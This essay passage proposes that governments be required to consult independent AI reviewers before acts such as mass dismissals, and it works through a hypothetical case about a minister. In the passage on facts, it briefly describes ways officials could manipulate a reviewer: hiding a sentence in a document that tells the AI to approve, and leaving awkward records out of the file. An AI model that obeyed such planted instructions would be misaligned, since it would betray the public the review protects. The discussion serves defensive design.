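Control over the settings matters as much as the choice of model. Anthropic lets operators, the businesses and developers who build on its models, change many defaults, such as switching off balanced perspectives to produce one-sided material for debate practice. A ministry that ran its own reviewer could tell it to consider only the budget, so the outside body should write and publish the reviewer's instructions.

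An AI also has no licence or office to lose. In the Washington Examiner's *Your AI sycophant will see you now*, a lawyer argues that licensed professionals are valuable because they tell clients what they do not want to hear. An adviser who wants promotion may keep quiet, though, and an AI has no such incentive. But a government can replace an AI reviewer with a more agreeable version far more quietly than it can fire a general. Someone with a job and a reputation at stake should answer for the review, such as a named official at the outside body who signs it.

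#### Facts, timing and force

An AI can read thousands of pages of original records in minutes, where a human adviser might see only a summary, but it depends on what people give it. Anthropic wants its model to be cautious about acting alone because the model often has limited context, cannot always verify claims, and may be the target of deliberate deception. An official who wants a clean review can leave out an awkward memo, or hide a sentence in a document telling the reviewer to approve. Under OpenAI's rules, instructions hidden in documents have no authority, but a model may not always follow those rules.

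Giving the reviewer direct access to the records would help, as would giving the people affected a right to add evidence. A senior official should certify that the file is complete, so that hiding something becomes a personal risk. The reviewer should list the facts it lacked.

Because an AI can answer in minutes, a decision-maker can consult it twice, once while the options are open and again on the final wording. The early consultation probably matters more, since Penda's clinics had to move their check earlier in the visit. But a quick answer gives nobody time to cool down, so a duty meant to guard against haste needs a separate waiting period. Decision-makers should also write down their own reasons before they see the AI's review, although the evidence that this improves judgment comes mainly from studies using puzzles.

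The best rule seems to be that deciders may override an AI's advice if they give written reasons. Without that requirement, they can easily ignore the advice, and a veto would let an AI that someone may have deceived overrule an elected minister. But requiring reasons does little to prevent abuse, because a decider who knows the act is wrong can still write a plausible justification.

To guard against abuse, the decider could be required to get the agreement of a judge or an independent commission whenever the AI finds signs that an instruction is illegal or a reprisal. The AI would select the cases that need a second human opinion, as software did in Swedish breast screening. If it missed the signs, the decider could still act without that agreement.

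Software makes the sanction easier to enforce, because a payroll system can reject an order that has no reference number. Courts could also declare the act void, as German courts do when an employer dismisses someone without consulting the works council. If the outside body keeps the file and the exact version of the model, a court can run the review again, which it could not do with a human adviser. The body can also plant false cases to estimate how often a reviewer catches bad instructions and how often it objects to sound ones. Past scandals would make poor tests, because the model's training data may include their outcomes.

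### A minister orders mass dismissals

Suppose a minister in an invented country wants to dismiss 1,200 of the food inspection agency's 4,000 staff by Friday. Each employee costs $50,000 a year, so the minister expects to save $60 million annually. The law requires an AI review whenever a public body dismisses more than 100 people within 90 days, counting separate batches together.

On Monday morning the minister writes a page of reasons, and the office declares which model it used to draft the order. The national audit office draws two reviewers by lot from other companies' models. The ministry's most senior civil servant certifies the file, which contains the order, the legal advice, the budget and the list of jobs. The head of the agency and the staff union have until Tuesday noon to add evidence. That afternoon the reviewers return three objections:

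- 300 of the 1,200 are port inspectors whom a statute requires the agency to employ;
- the budget leaves out severance pay of $40,000 each, or $48 million, so the saving in the first year would be $12 million instead of $60 million;
- parliament has not approved the cut.

The objection about parliament is mistaken, because parliament approved the cut last month, but nobody had put the vote in the file. The office adds the vote, and the reviewers drop the objection. The minister accepts the objection about the inspectors and reduces the list to 900.

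The minister overrides the objection about money, writing that the later savings justify the cost. Dismissing 900 people would save only $9 million in the first year, after $36 million in severance pay, but $45 million in each later year. The override goes to the audit office and a parliamentary committee on Wednesday. The minister must wait until Monday and then confirm the order personally, or it lapses. Once the minister confirms it, the payroll office receives the order's reference number, and the ministry publishes the override along with the dismissals, which take effect one working day later than the minister wanted.

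If the minister had claimed an emergency, such as staff destroying records, the rule could have allowed an immediate suspension on full pay while the dismissals waited for review. The ministry can reverse a suspension, so this would meet most urgent needs without an exemption that any angry minister could claim. If a minister bypassed the review and emailed the agency's managers, payroll would reject the order.

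Suppose the minister's real aim is to remove 40 inspectors who are investigating a party donor. The ministry's file does not mention the investigation, but one of the inspectors sends the reviewers a note about it. All 40 are on the list, whereas a random choice of 1,200 people from 4,000 would have included about 12 of them. The reviewers flag a possible reprisal, and the minister now needs the civil service commission's agreement. If the inspectors had been too frightened to write, the reviewers would have had no reason to count those names, and the review would have looked much the same as before. The audit office would still have a record of the list, which a court or journalist could use later.

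### Objections to the duty

The few days a consultation might take matter little for a dismissal, but a commander under attack cannot wait that long. Urgent military orders would need an exemption with a review afterwards, which would give decision-makers a reason to call more orders urgent. The American government has used the Endangered Species Act's national security clause to exempt a whole industry. An exemption that expires after a few hours and covers only steps that cannot wait would be harder to apply too widely.

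The duty could also dilute responsibility. Someone who hears that the AI found nothing wrong may stop worrying, as some commanders seem to after a lawyer's "no legal objection". The court in the takeover case insisted that executives exercise "independent human judgment", according to Thomson Reuters. A statute could state that a clean review is no defense in court, and could limit reviewers to listing objections and missing facts, without giving approval. This would remove the legal excuse, but deciders might still feel reassured. Others might follow a mistaken objection to avoid explaining an override later.

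The company that makes the reviewer also gains power, because its training shapes what the reviewer objects to. In *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues criticize Anthropic for leaving its ethical terms undefined and want it to base them on human rights law. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants models to follow a chain of command even when some people dislike the result, because it values human autonomy.

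The maker has less power over decisions if the decider can override the advice, if several makers supply the models, and if each model's version stays fixed until the outside body has tested a new one. The reviewer could also judge an instruction against the law and the decider's own stated aims, which would leave less room for the maker's values. These measures don't help when the decider runs the company that made the model. A company cannot get an independent opinion from a model it trained, even if it has told the model that it can refuse its maker. Its executives would have to consult a competitor's model, and the people who trained that model might benefit from the delay.
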